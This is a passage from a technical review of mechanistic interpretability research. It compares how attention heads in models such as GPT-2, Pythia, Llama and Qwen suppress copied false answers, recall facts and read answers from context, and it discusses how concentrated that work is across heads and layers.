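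The first three rows support the suppression explanation. Both heads attended mainly to the false answer and lowered its logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the model. They did not specifically boost the true answer, whose logit in their outputs was below the average for their layers. So in GPT-2 small, the heads that most favor the true fact do so by suppressing the copied false answer.

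Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, without changing their other attention weights, and the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised it from 30% to 50%.

This intervention only amplifies what the heads write when they attend to "Google", so it doesn't make them retrieve anything from "iPhone". "Apple" must already have a fairly high score from other components, and it becomes the top prediction once the score for "Google" falls far enough.

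### When the stated answer is true

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the last row of the table by putting the true answer in the first sentence and strengthening the same heads. The share of true answers fell steadily. At ten times the normal attention strength, the share was below 70% in both models, and Pythia often continued with "the" or "also". If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should have done little harm. They therefore suppress copies in general, whether or not the copied statement is true.

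A suppressor head can also specialize in a topic. In Pythia-6.9B, the weights of L20H18, one of the strengthened heads, relate mainly to places and languages. L15H7 in Yu and colleagues' experiments could be a similar suppressor, though nobody has run this test on it. Another Pythia head, L24H5, favored the answer stated in the prompt when the answers were places, but favored the true answer when they were languages. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

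Campregher and colleagues also examined where the true answer comes from once the false one is suppressed. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name already contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Strengthening the heads tenfold produced the true answer on 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the rest, where 45% of the answers were neither the true nor the stated one. Much of the apparent gain in factual recall in GPT-2 small may therefore come from copying from the subject instead of from the false statement. In Pythia-6.9B, fewer prompts had the answer in the subject's name, and strengthening the heads on the others still raised the share of true answers from about 30% to 40%.

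Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another problem with the GPT-2 data. Without the false statement, the model's top prediction was the true answer on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so on many prompts there was no successful recall to restore. The main result held when they kept only prompts that the model could answer. Strengthening the two heads raised the true answer's share from 5% to 46%, counting only cases where the model gave either the true answer or the false one from the prompt.

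### Evidence that heads also extract the fact

Suppression isn't the whole explanation in larger models. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with prompts that state, for example, that the capital of France is Rome. For prompts where the model still answered "Paris", they blocked the final token's attention to different words in the prompt.

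In the middle and late layers of GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, as expected if the model was otherwise copying the false city. But blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely. The final token therefore gets information about the true capital from the subject, even when the statement is false. It also gets some from "France" in the question.

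These results are compatible with those from GPT-2 small. Ortu and colleagues averaged over prompts on which a small model nearly always repeated the falsehood, while Jin and colleagues selected cases in which a larger model gave the recalled fact instead. Extraction should be easier to detect when it determines the answer.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about the capital. The model predicted the true city 97.6% of the time, but it now mostly copied "Paris" from the prompt instead of extracting it from "France". The mechanism that produces the right answer can therefore depend on what else the prompt contains.

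They used path patching to find attention heads that promoted either the remembered answer or the one stated in the prompt. Across eight models, removing the heads that promoted the stated answer raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, while removing those that promoted the remembered answer raised the average share of stated answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads can therefore have a large effect in both directions, unlike scaling the single head in Pythia-1.4b.

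### In-context and parametric heads in newer models

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for a similar division in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In one example, a passage describes Mike Tyson as a firefighter, and the question asks what he has worked as. The model can answer "firefighter" from the passage or "boxer" from memory.

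Researchers estimated each head's contribution to an answer by tracing the answer's score backward through the network. For each head, they took the average contribution when the model repeated a false answer from a passage and subtracted the average contribution when the model answered correctly without a passage. They called the 100 heads with the highest differences in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest parametric heads.

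The evidence that the two groups of heads are really distinct comes from interventions, because taking both ends of any ranking produces two groups. In Llama, removing 20 heads of the relevant type reduced performance by 14 to 64%, depending on the dataset and the type of passage. Removing 100 reduced it by 44 to 69%, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Removing the selected heads also hurt performance on a set of questions that wasn't used to choose them.

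The parametric and in-context heads aren't fully independent. Removing the parametric heads did little harm when the model had a passage, and slightly helped it repeat false passages. Removing the in-context heads also hurt answers from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "task heads", which process the question and so are needed wherever the answer comes from, from "retrieval heads", which copy the answer from the passage.

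They tested two of these roles more directly. For parametric heads, they saved the heads' outputs on a prompt about one person, inserted them while the model processed a question about someone else, and checked whether the model gave the first person's details. For retrieval heads, they increased attention to a poem title hidden in a biography and checked whether the model copied it. The table shows how much of the expected answer appeared in the output, with the result for random heads in parentheses.

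| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric heads | 38.8% (6.7%) | 44.0% (13.0%) | 34.8% (6.8%) |
| Retrieval heads | 93.5% (15.9%) | 97.0% (8.6%) | 87.4% (3.9%) |

The division between copying and recall therefore holds in these models, although the evidence is stronger for copying. But parametric heads occur in early layers as well as late ones, so only some of them can be the upper heads described earlier, which extract attributes at the final token.

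The study can't show whether newer models also rely on suppression, because it counts only contributions that raise the answer's score. The best available evidence comes from Dotsinski and colleagues, who applied Ortu and colleagues' method to Llama 3.1 8B. Only one head, L27H20, strongly favored the stated answer, and the effects favoring the true one were spread over many heads. Turning off L27H20 or strengthening two of the heads that favored the truth raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the mechanism is less concentrated in Llama, or direct logit attribution misses the important heads.

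### From contradictions to ordinary recall

People rarely tell a model something false, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then ask it about the same fact. Experiments with such prompts might therefore show how models handle unusual text rather than how they recall facts.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) supports this doubt. In Gemma-2b, removing almost any attention layer or MLP made the true capital less likely on a plain question but more likely when a persuasive false paragraph came first. The paper also tested the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the answer stated in the prompt after a single false sentence. After a false paragraph, removing two of those four decreased that probability instead. For L9H3, the change went from +0.13 to −0.17. A label such as "memory head" may therefore apply only to the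 kind of prompt used to assign it.

The prompt's wording can affect the answer as much as any attention head. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time, with its heads unchanged. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 models. After a false statement, Qwen3-14B never preferred the remembered capital when the prompt continued with a question, but did so 95% of the time when it continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In some models, adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question also changed the result considerably, though not always in the same direction.

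A passage in the prompt can stop a model from giving its remembered answer without contradicting the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which six models stopped giving their remembered answers in over 60% of cases when the prompt began with a passage, even an irrelevant one. A low rate of remembered answers can also mean that the model never learned the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues found that GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name who wrote the books used in the test, even when the prompt contained no false statement.

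Researchers need contradictions to separate copying from recall. If the prompt says that Apple developed the iPhone, the answer "Apple" could be copied from the prompt or recalled. Other kinds of text also support some of the main conclusions. McDougall and colleagues worked out what L10H7 does from ordinary web text, so the evidence that it is a suppressor doesn't depend on false statements. Kahardipraja and colleagues' parametric heads were necessary to answer questions with no passage. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, information about the relation reached the final token before information about the subject, as it does in ordinary recall.

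The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over. The rise from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 small shows how easily suppression can counteract the copying of a false answer from the prompt, but "iPhone was developed by" contains no false answer to copy. In "Microsoft Office was developed by", the right answer, "Microsoft", is already in the prompt, so copy suppression would probably make it less likely.

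## Whether a small set of heads does most of the work

In the sentence about Mary and John, three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads copy the right name to the final token. Results like this suggest that a few upper heads do most of the work, but "a few heads" can mean four different things:

- Few heads write one answer, such as "Italy" on the Colosseum prompt.
- Few heads serve a whole task, such as naming the capital of any country.
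- The same few heads serve all facts.
- The work falls in few layers, however many heads those layers use.

Even if only a few heads write each answer, they may not be the same heads for every fact. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and ten of them write each answer. Over 100 facts, the model might use the same ten heads every time, or a different ten for each fact, using all 1,000 in total. An experiment on a single fact can't distinguish these two cases.

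### Measures of concentration

For a single answer, direct logit attribution gives each head $h$ a contribution $d_h$ to the answer's score. The share that belongs to the $k$ largest contributions is

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{top } k} |d_h|}{\sum_h |d_h|}$$

The absolute values matter because some heads lower the score. Suppose two heads add 4 and 3, a suppression head subtracts 2, and ten other heads add 0.1 each. The net total is 6, so the two largest heads would seem to supply 117% of it. The absolute values sum to 10, so the same two heads' share is 70%.

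For a whole task, experimenters remove heads in order of importance until the model fails. If $P_0$ is normal performance and $P_k$ is performance without the top $k$ heads, the number of heads removed before failure is

$$k_{80} = \min\left\{k : \frac{P_0 - P_k}{P_0} \geq 0.8\right\}$$

The 80% cutoff comes from *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026); other researchers remove a fixed number of heads and report how much performance drops. Either way, the result means little without a comparison with random heads. Self-repair can make $k_{80}$ too large. The count can also be misleadingly small, because removing a single head that supplies something every later head depends on can break the task, even if that head does little to extract the fact or move the answer.

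To find out whether different facts use the same heads, researchers compare the sets of heads $A$ and $B$ that serve two facts or two tasks. The Jaccard similarity is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For layers, Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If $x_\ell$ is the effect of layer $\ell$ and the model has $L$ layers,

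$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L \sum_i x_i}$$

The coefficient is 0 if all $L$ layers have equal effects and $1 - 1/L$ if one layer has all of the effect. With four layers, effects of 1, 1, 1, 1 give 0, and effects of 4, 0, 0, 0 give 0.75.

### Earlier counts on one scale

The table below expresses counts from the earlier sections as shares of all the heads in each model.

| Model | Heads counted | Number | Share |
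|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | extract the attribute on at least 10% of queries each | 7 of 1,200 | 0.6% |
| GPT-2 medium | attend to a country and promote its capital | 7 of 384 | 1.8% |
| GPT-2 small | name movers | 3 of 144 | 2.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | have a matching subject-attribute pair in their weights | 150 of 1,200 | 12.5% |
| GPT-2 small | whole name circuit | 26 of 144 | 18% |
| GPT-2 XL | implement at least one relation, according to MAPS | 250 of 1,200 | 21% |
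| OLMo-7B | active on at least some of 160 facts | 423 of 1,024 | 41% |

Wang and colleagues report 1.1% for the name circuit rather than 18% because they counted each head separately at every token position. Neither figure includes the MLPs.

The counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Heads that write one kind of answer make up 1 or 2% of a model's heads, while those that contribute to any of a wide range of facts make up between an eighth and two fifths. The counts also depend on the threshold for including a head, and MAPS uses a lenient one.

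### Heads that write one answer

The best evidence that a single answer depends mainly on a few heads comes from copying tasks. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a short passage in a long unrelated text and asked the model to repeat information from the passage. For each token the model wrote, they counted a head as active if the token it attended to most was in the passage and matched the token written.

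| Model | Total heads | Active per token, on average | Active at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 13.0 (1.3%) | 238 (23%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 9.7 (1.4%) | 149 (22%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,152 | 20.2 (1.8%) | 415 (36%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 6.2 (0.4%) | 172 (11%) |
| Phi-4 mini | 768 | 6.1 (0.8%) | 176 (23%) |

In every model, fewer than 2% of heads were active for a typical token, but 15 to 29 times as many were active for at least one token. A head needs only one match to be included in the larger count, so some of the 238 heads counted in Llama 3.1 8B may rarely contribute anything.

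Lin and colleagues emphasize how much the set of active heads changes from token to token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between the heads active for one token and those active for the next was 0.28. The similarity with a fixed list of the 20 heads that retrieve most often was 0.35. The highest possible similarity between a set of 13 active heads and a list of 20 is 0.65, and a similarity of 0.35 means that eight or nine heads belong to both. So for a typical token, most of the active heads still come from the fixed list.

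Lin and colleagues then tested whether the model needs the heads that are active at each step. They ran each step once to identify the active heads, discarded the result, and ran the step again with those heads masked. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list or at random. When they increased the number of masked heads to 20, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Other heads became active in response, including about five to seven from the fixed list, but they didn't restore the answer. The comparison somewhat favors the active heads, because the researchers chose them after checking which heads were attending to the word the model was about to write.

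Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, reached even smaller numbers for a narrower task. They gave five models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families a record with a website and its IP address, then asked for one of the two. To find the responsible heads, they:

1. removed each head and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell
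2. patched the 50 most important heads between the retrieval question and another question about the same record
3. kept heads whose removal hurt retrieval more than it hurt control questions, such as what "IP" stands for
4. discarded heads that also responded to networking vocabulary when there was no record to read.

Between one and nine heads per model passed the selection steps, out of 128 to 1,152. These steps select heads specific to the task, so a general copying head could contribute much of the answer and still fail the third or fourth step. A classifier using only the selected heads recognized retrieval questions with at least 99.5% accuracy. The heads therefore carry a clear signal about the task, but this accuracy doesn't measure how much they contribute to the answer.

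The evidence that a few heads account for most of the effect is weaker for recalled facts. Recall in Pythia-2.8b is additive, meaning that several contributions sum to produce the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the effects favoring the true answer were spread over many heads.

### Heads that serve a whole task

Removing a few dozen heads can disable a current model's ability to answer questions about a text. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) provides the clearest case, using questions that require the model to understand a passage rather than match its wording. For example, a long text might mention that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask which character has been to France. A head can help by attending to "Eiffel Tower" and writing "Yuki". Methods that look for heads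 attending to the word the model writes next would miss this head.

Their method, LOCOS, scores a head by what it writes toward the answer. In the notation of the first section, $c_{j \to y}$ is the head's contribution to the right token $y$ from position $j$. If the relevant passage occupies positions $N$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the score is the average over answer tokens of

$$\sum_{j \in N} c_{j \to y} \;-\; \frac{|N|}{n-|N|}\sum_{j \notin N} c_{j \to y}$$

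The fraction scales the contribution from the rest of the prompt down to the length of the passage. In the researchers' illustrative example, a 12-token passage in a 3,000-token prompt adds 4.7 to the score of "Yuki", and the rest of the prompt adds 58.3. Scaling reduces the 58.3 to 0.23, and subtracting that from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5. Without this correction, a head that raised the scores of common names regardless of the passage would look important.

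Gema and colleagues removed a head by replacing its query with an average query, so the current token no longer influenced where the head attended. The table shows the results of removing 50 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads this way. The score measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct one, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Heads removed | Answer score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 highest by LOCOS | 0.000 |
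| 50 that most often copy words literally, chosen on a copying test | 0.292 |
| 50 that most often copy words literally, chosen on the same kind of questions | 0.337 |
| Random heads, up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |

About 4% of the heads are necessary for this task. Removing only the top five lowered the score by one fifth, to 0.321, so the task depends on more than those five. Removing 50 heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models tested and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

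LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's score, so removing them would lower that score even if they had nothing to do with reading the passage. To check for this, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the lowest LOCOS scores, whose contributions to the answer are also large but come mostly from outside the passage, and found almost no effect.

The same 50 heads matter in other tests that use a long text. In Qwen3-8B, removing them cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on questions that track objects through a story. The results were less consistent in other models. In both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1-32B, removing the literal copying heads reduced accuracy more on the questions about several paragraphs.

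A group of heads can be necessary even when its members aren't individually important. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, and its top ten shared only two heads with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They advise treating the selected heads as collectively important.

The best evidence on how current-scale models recall facts concerns country names. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in Mistral-7B that specialize in a topic. They collected each head's outputs on many questions, tried to reconstruct them using only the unembedding vectors of country names, and ranked the heads by how well this worked. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs while the model answered trivia questions.

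Reversing eight of the 1,024 heads was enough to noticeably lower performance on questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. When the researchers chose heads with the logit lens instead, performance fell equally on both kinds of questions, so those heads were important but not specific to countries.

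Reversing a head has a larger effect than removing it. If a head adds 2 to the score of "Italy", removing it lowers the score by 2, but reversing it lowers the score by 4 because the head now subtracts 2. The eight heads can therefore control country answers even if they don't normally supply most of them. Similarly, reversing 16 heads in an image-captioning model removed almost all color words from its captions, but this doesn't show that those heads normally supply most of the color words.

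The MAPS experiments used ordinary removal. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing the selected heads impaired recall of capitals but hardly affected recall of products. The evidence therefore supports the view that a small set of heads is mostly responsible for reading answers out of a text and for recalling some relations, but it doesn't support this for every kind of recall.

### Whether all facts use the same heads

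Most of the evidence is against a small set of heads handling every fact. The heads that LOCOS selects don't, because removing them left recall from memory near its normal level. Gema and colleagues tested this with questions about which country a city is in, 100 questions about very well-known subjects, and simple sums. They averaged the three results, and the facts were easy, so a modest loss on more obscure facts could have gone unnoticed. Still, a model that can answer from memory after losing nearly all ability to answer from a passage must use largely different heads for the two tasks.

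Heads that write recalled facts also specialize by topic. In Mistral-7B, Basile and colleagues found that the words that best described one head's output were nationalities, another's were months, and a third's were numbers. They saw the same pattern in an image-reading model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, when they compared the top 16 heads for different sets of pictures. Two sets of digit images shared many of these heads, as did two sets of aerial and satellite images. Reversing the heads for digits also made the model worse at recognizing traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Related tasks therefore share heads, but they found no general set for all tasks.

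Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, studied how relations are distributed over heads. They gave four Llama and Qwen3 models sentences with two names blanked out, had the models fill in the blanks, and recorded each head's output just before the second name. They then used a linear classifier to identify the relation between the names from these outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, with five relations to choose from, the classifier was right 91.1% of the time when given each head's output separately and 86.8% when given the combined attention state, so knowing which head carries a signal helps identify the relation.

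To measure concentration, they split the classifier's decision into contributions from individual heads:

$$\text{HeadScore}_h = \sum_{m \in h} \Delta W_m\, x_m$$

Here $x_m$ is one number from the head's output, and $\Delta W_m$ is how strongly the classifier uses that number to favor the chosen relation over the others. The researchers counted how many heads it took to reach 95% of the total, ignoring signs. This applies the share of direct effect defined above to the classifier's decision instead of the model's next word.

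The number of heads needed varied between relations, and the classifier was more precise for relations that needed fewer. With 16 relations to choose from, its combined score for precision and completeness was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to, but only 40% for the vaguer relation "part of". Relations with many possible answers were also harder to identify. However, Popovič and Färber stress that this concentration is a property of the classifier. A classifier can rely on five heads because they are the easiest to read, even if the model uses fifty.

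A larger fixed set might still serve many facts. The 100 heads that Kahardipraja and colleagues removed from Llama 3.1 8B are about a tenth of the total, and some of them process the question, which would make them useful for almost any fact. But Hakimi and colleagues found many heads in OLMo-7B that each served only one fact. Facts plausibly share many of the heads that process the question and fewer of the heads that write the answer.

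### Whether the work falls in few layers

Only a few attention layers extract each answer, but which layers do so varies between answers. In the extraction experiments on GPT-2 XL, the attention output ranked the eventual answer first in an average of 2.15 of the 48 layers per query. The 150 heads whose weights contained matching subject-attribute pairs were mostly in layers 24 to 45, which make up almost half of the network.

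LOCOS reports a similar concentration in some current models and a much weaker one in others. In these models, groups of heads share keys and values. The table shows where the ten highest-scoring groups were.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers of the top ten groups, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 29–34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 30–38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 54–62 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 41–53 |
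| OLMo-3.1-32B | 64 | 27–57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0–47 |

Part of the concentration could come from the method. LOCOS measures direct contributions, so late heads tend to score higher whatever they do, because fewer layers remain to transform their output. Gema and colleagues checked Gemma-3-27B with a version of LOCOS that corrects for the later layers, and ranked the heads of two other models by activation patching. The top heads were still in the upper layers. But when they ranked heads by literal copying, high scores also appeared in early and middle layers, so where the high-scoring heads appear depends partly on the ranking method.

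Choe and colleagues measured how concentrated the effects are at an earlier stage, when the model builds the subject's vector. Using causal tracing, they added noise to the subject's input vectors, restored the normal output of one attention layer or MLP at the subject's last token, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the effects were spread fairly evenly across layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, the attention effect was concentrated in the fourth layer.

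The model may not need a layer that has such a large effect. In a second test, Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector but kept one layer's output disrupted. They did this for the attention layer and the MLP layer where the effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Effect lost without the attention layer | Effect lost without the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
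| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

In the Qwen-based models, restoring the fourth attention layer recovers much of the answer, but disrupting it does little harm. Choe and colleagues suggest that information reaches its destination by other routes, which fits the redundant paths that other researchers found in the subject's vector. Setting five consecutive attention layers to zero greatly reduced the number of words related to the subject among the model's top predictions. So the early attention layers matter as a group, and the high Gini coefficient makes one of them look more important than it is.

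The differences between model families are less consistent than the averages suggest. Among the 17 models tested, LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the last experiment, early attention contributed in GPT-2 Large in the first, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Each model was tested on only 100 facts.

### Differences between architectures and sizes

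How widely a model spreads a task across its heads may depend on its size, since larger models have more heads, but Venkatesh argues that it depends more on the type of attention. He compared three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads he had to remove to cause 80% damage on three tasks. The factual task includes only facts that every model in the family knew.

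| Model | Total heads | Choosing the right name | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh's paper gives the number of heads for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B as both one and eight. The discrepancy matters because Venkatesh describes a sharp change from a partly distributed mechanism in that model to a single bottleneck in the next larger one.

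The large difference between the families isn't evidence that one upper head recalls all facts in Qwen, because the critical head in the two larger models is in layer 0. Attention there reads the word vectors before any other layer has processed the subject. Removing all attention in that layer eliminated 97.2% of factual accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 92.8% in the largest. The critical head for choosing names is also in layer 0. A component that acts before enrichment begins and is necessary for unrelated tasks probably supplies something basic, such as a combined representation of words split into several tokens. Every later head would then depend on it, so $k_{80}$ would be small even if many heads recall facts.

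"One head" also means something different in the two families. These Qwen models use grouped-query attention, with six or seven heads sharing one set of keys and values, so removing that set affects all of them. This explains only part of the gap, because seven heads would still be far fewer than 50 or 93. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. The prompts for the factual task also differed, as Pythia completed sentences while Qwen answered questions.

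The number of heads that had to be removed to disable Pythia-6.9B depended heavily on the facts chosen. It was 93 for the 84 facts that all three Pythia models answered correctly, but four for all 357 facts that Pythia-6.9B answered correctly. Venkatesh attributes the difference to the shared facts being easier. If so, well-known facts have more backup heads, and tests that use only those facts will underestimate how much the work is concentrated in a few heads.

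At baseline, Pythia-160M preferred the right name by a logit difference of only 0.29, whereas Dahiya and Blondin measured 3.79 for the same model on their prompts. A little damage is enough to remove 80% of such a small lead, so the counts of two to five heads are hard to compare with the circuit in GPT-2 small.

Other models with grouped-query attention don't show a similar bottleneck among their upper heads. In Qwen3-8B, removing the five highest-scoring LOCOS heads lowered the score by only a fifth. In Lin and colleagues' copying experiments, the same model had 20 active heads per token, more than three times as many as Llama 2 13B, which has more heads in total and doesn't use grouped-query attention. These experiments measured different things, but they make it unlikely that grouped-query attention generally produces a bottleneck.

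Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either. The number of heads needed to continue repeated sequences rose slightly from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, while the number needed to choose names stayed at two or three.

### Whether a head is the right unit

All of these counts treat each head as a single component with one job. That could be wrong, because a head may do several unrelated jobs or share a job with other heads.

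*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example of a head with several functions in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps the model track line length. On a wide range of texts, the same head also connected the two parts of split years, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. The three behaviors formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. For years, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. The researchers found this range by testing every year and can't explain it.

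Such a head distorts comparisons between tasks. If one task uses the line lengths and another uses the years, they would appear to share a mechanism when they share only a component. Removing the head would also impair both tasks, which could make it look general-purpose.

A head that appears in many tasks can also perform the same general function in all of them. Another head in the same model helps choose the answer to multiple-choice questions, but the texts that activate it most strongly contain no such questions. It seems to copy content that earlier layers have marked as relevant, such as the letter of an answer, a sentiment label or the name of a speaker. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behavior, but they have examined only a handful of examples and can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

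A third head shows how much a head's apparent role can depend on other heads. In sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, it attended from the country to the one foreign city in 98% of 185 cases. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had moved information about Zambia to that position, so a count of the heads involved should include both. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

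Units smaller than a whole head are not always better. Kadir and colleagues tried to use a single dimension of a head's output to detect the retrieval of network records. On data from a new source, this did worse than chance in three of five models, while the classifier that used whole heads remained reliable. So in most of their models, the signal is spread over many dimensions of the head.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of a job shared between heads in a much smaller model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method ignores the boundaries between heads and splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. The goal is that any one input needs only a few pieces, and that removing any combination of the others barely changes the output, even when an adversary picks the most damaging combination.

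In the second attention layer, each of the query and key pieces examined spanned more than one head. One query piece and one key piece together made the model attend to recent words. A researcher using the usual method would have credited this to a single "previous-token head", which gave about 60% of its attention to the preceding word. But removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent words in every head that normally attended to them, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference. Although these heads shared a mechanism for attending to recent words, they seemed to read mostly different information from them.

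Luger and colleagues wrote that they had no confirmed example of a behavior spread over several heads in a real language model. They meant a behavior that becomes clear only in a group of heads, so attention to the previous word doesn't fit, because it is easy to see in one head. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise distinguish sharing a computation between heads from packing more computations into a layer than it has heads, and they don't claim to have shown such packing.

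The same kind of decomposition could raise or lower the counts for factual recall. The 150 heads of GPT-2 XL might share a few rules for attending to a subject, which would make the mechanism simpler than the count makes it look. Or a single name mover, which also implements many other relations, might split into dozens of pieces.
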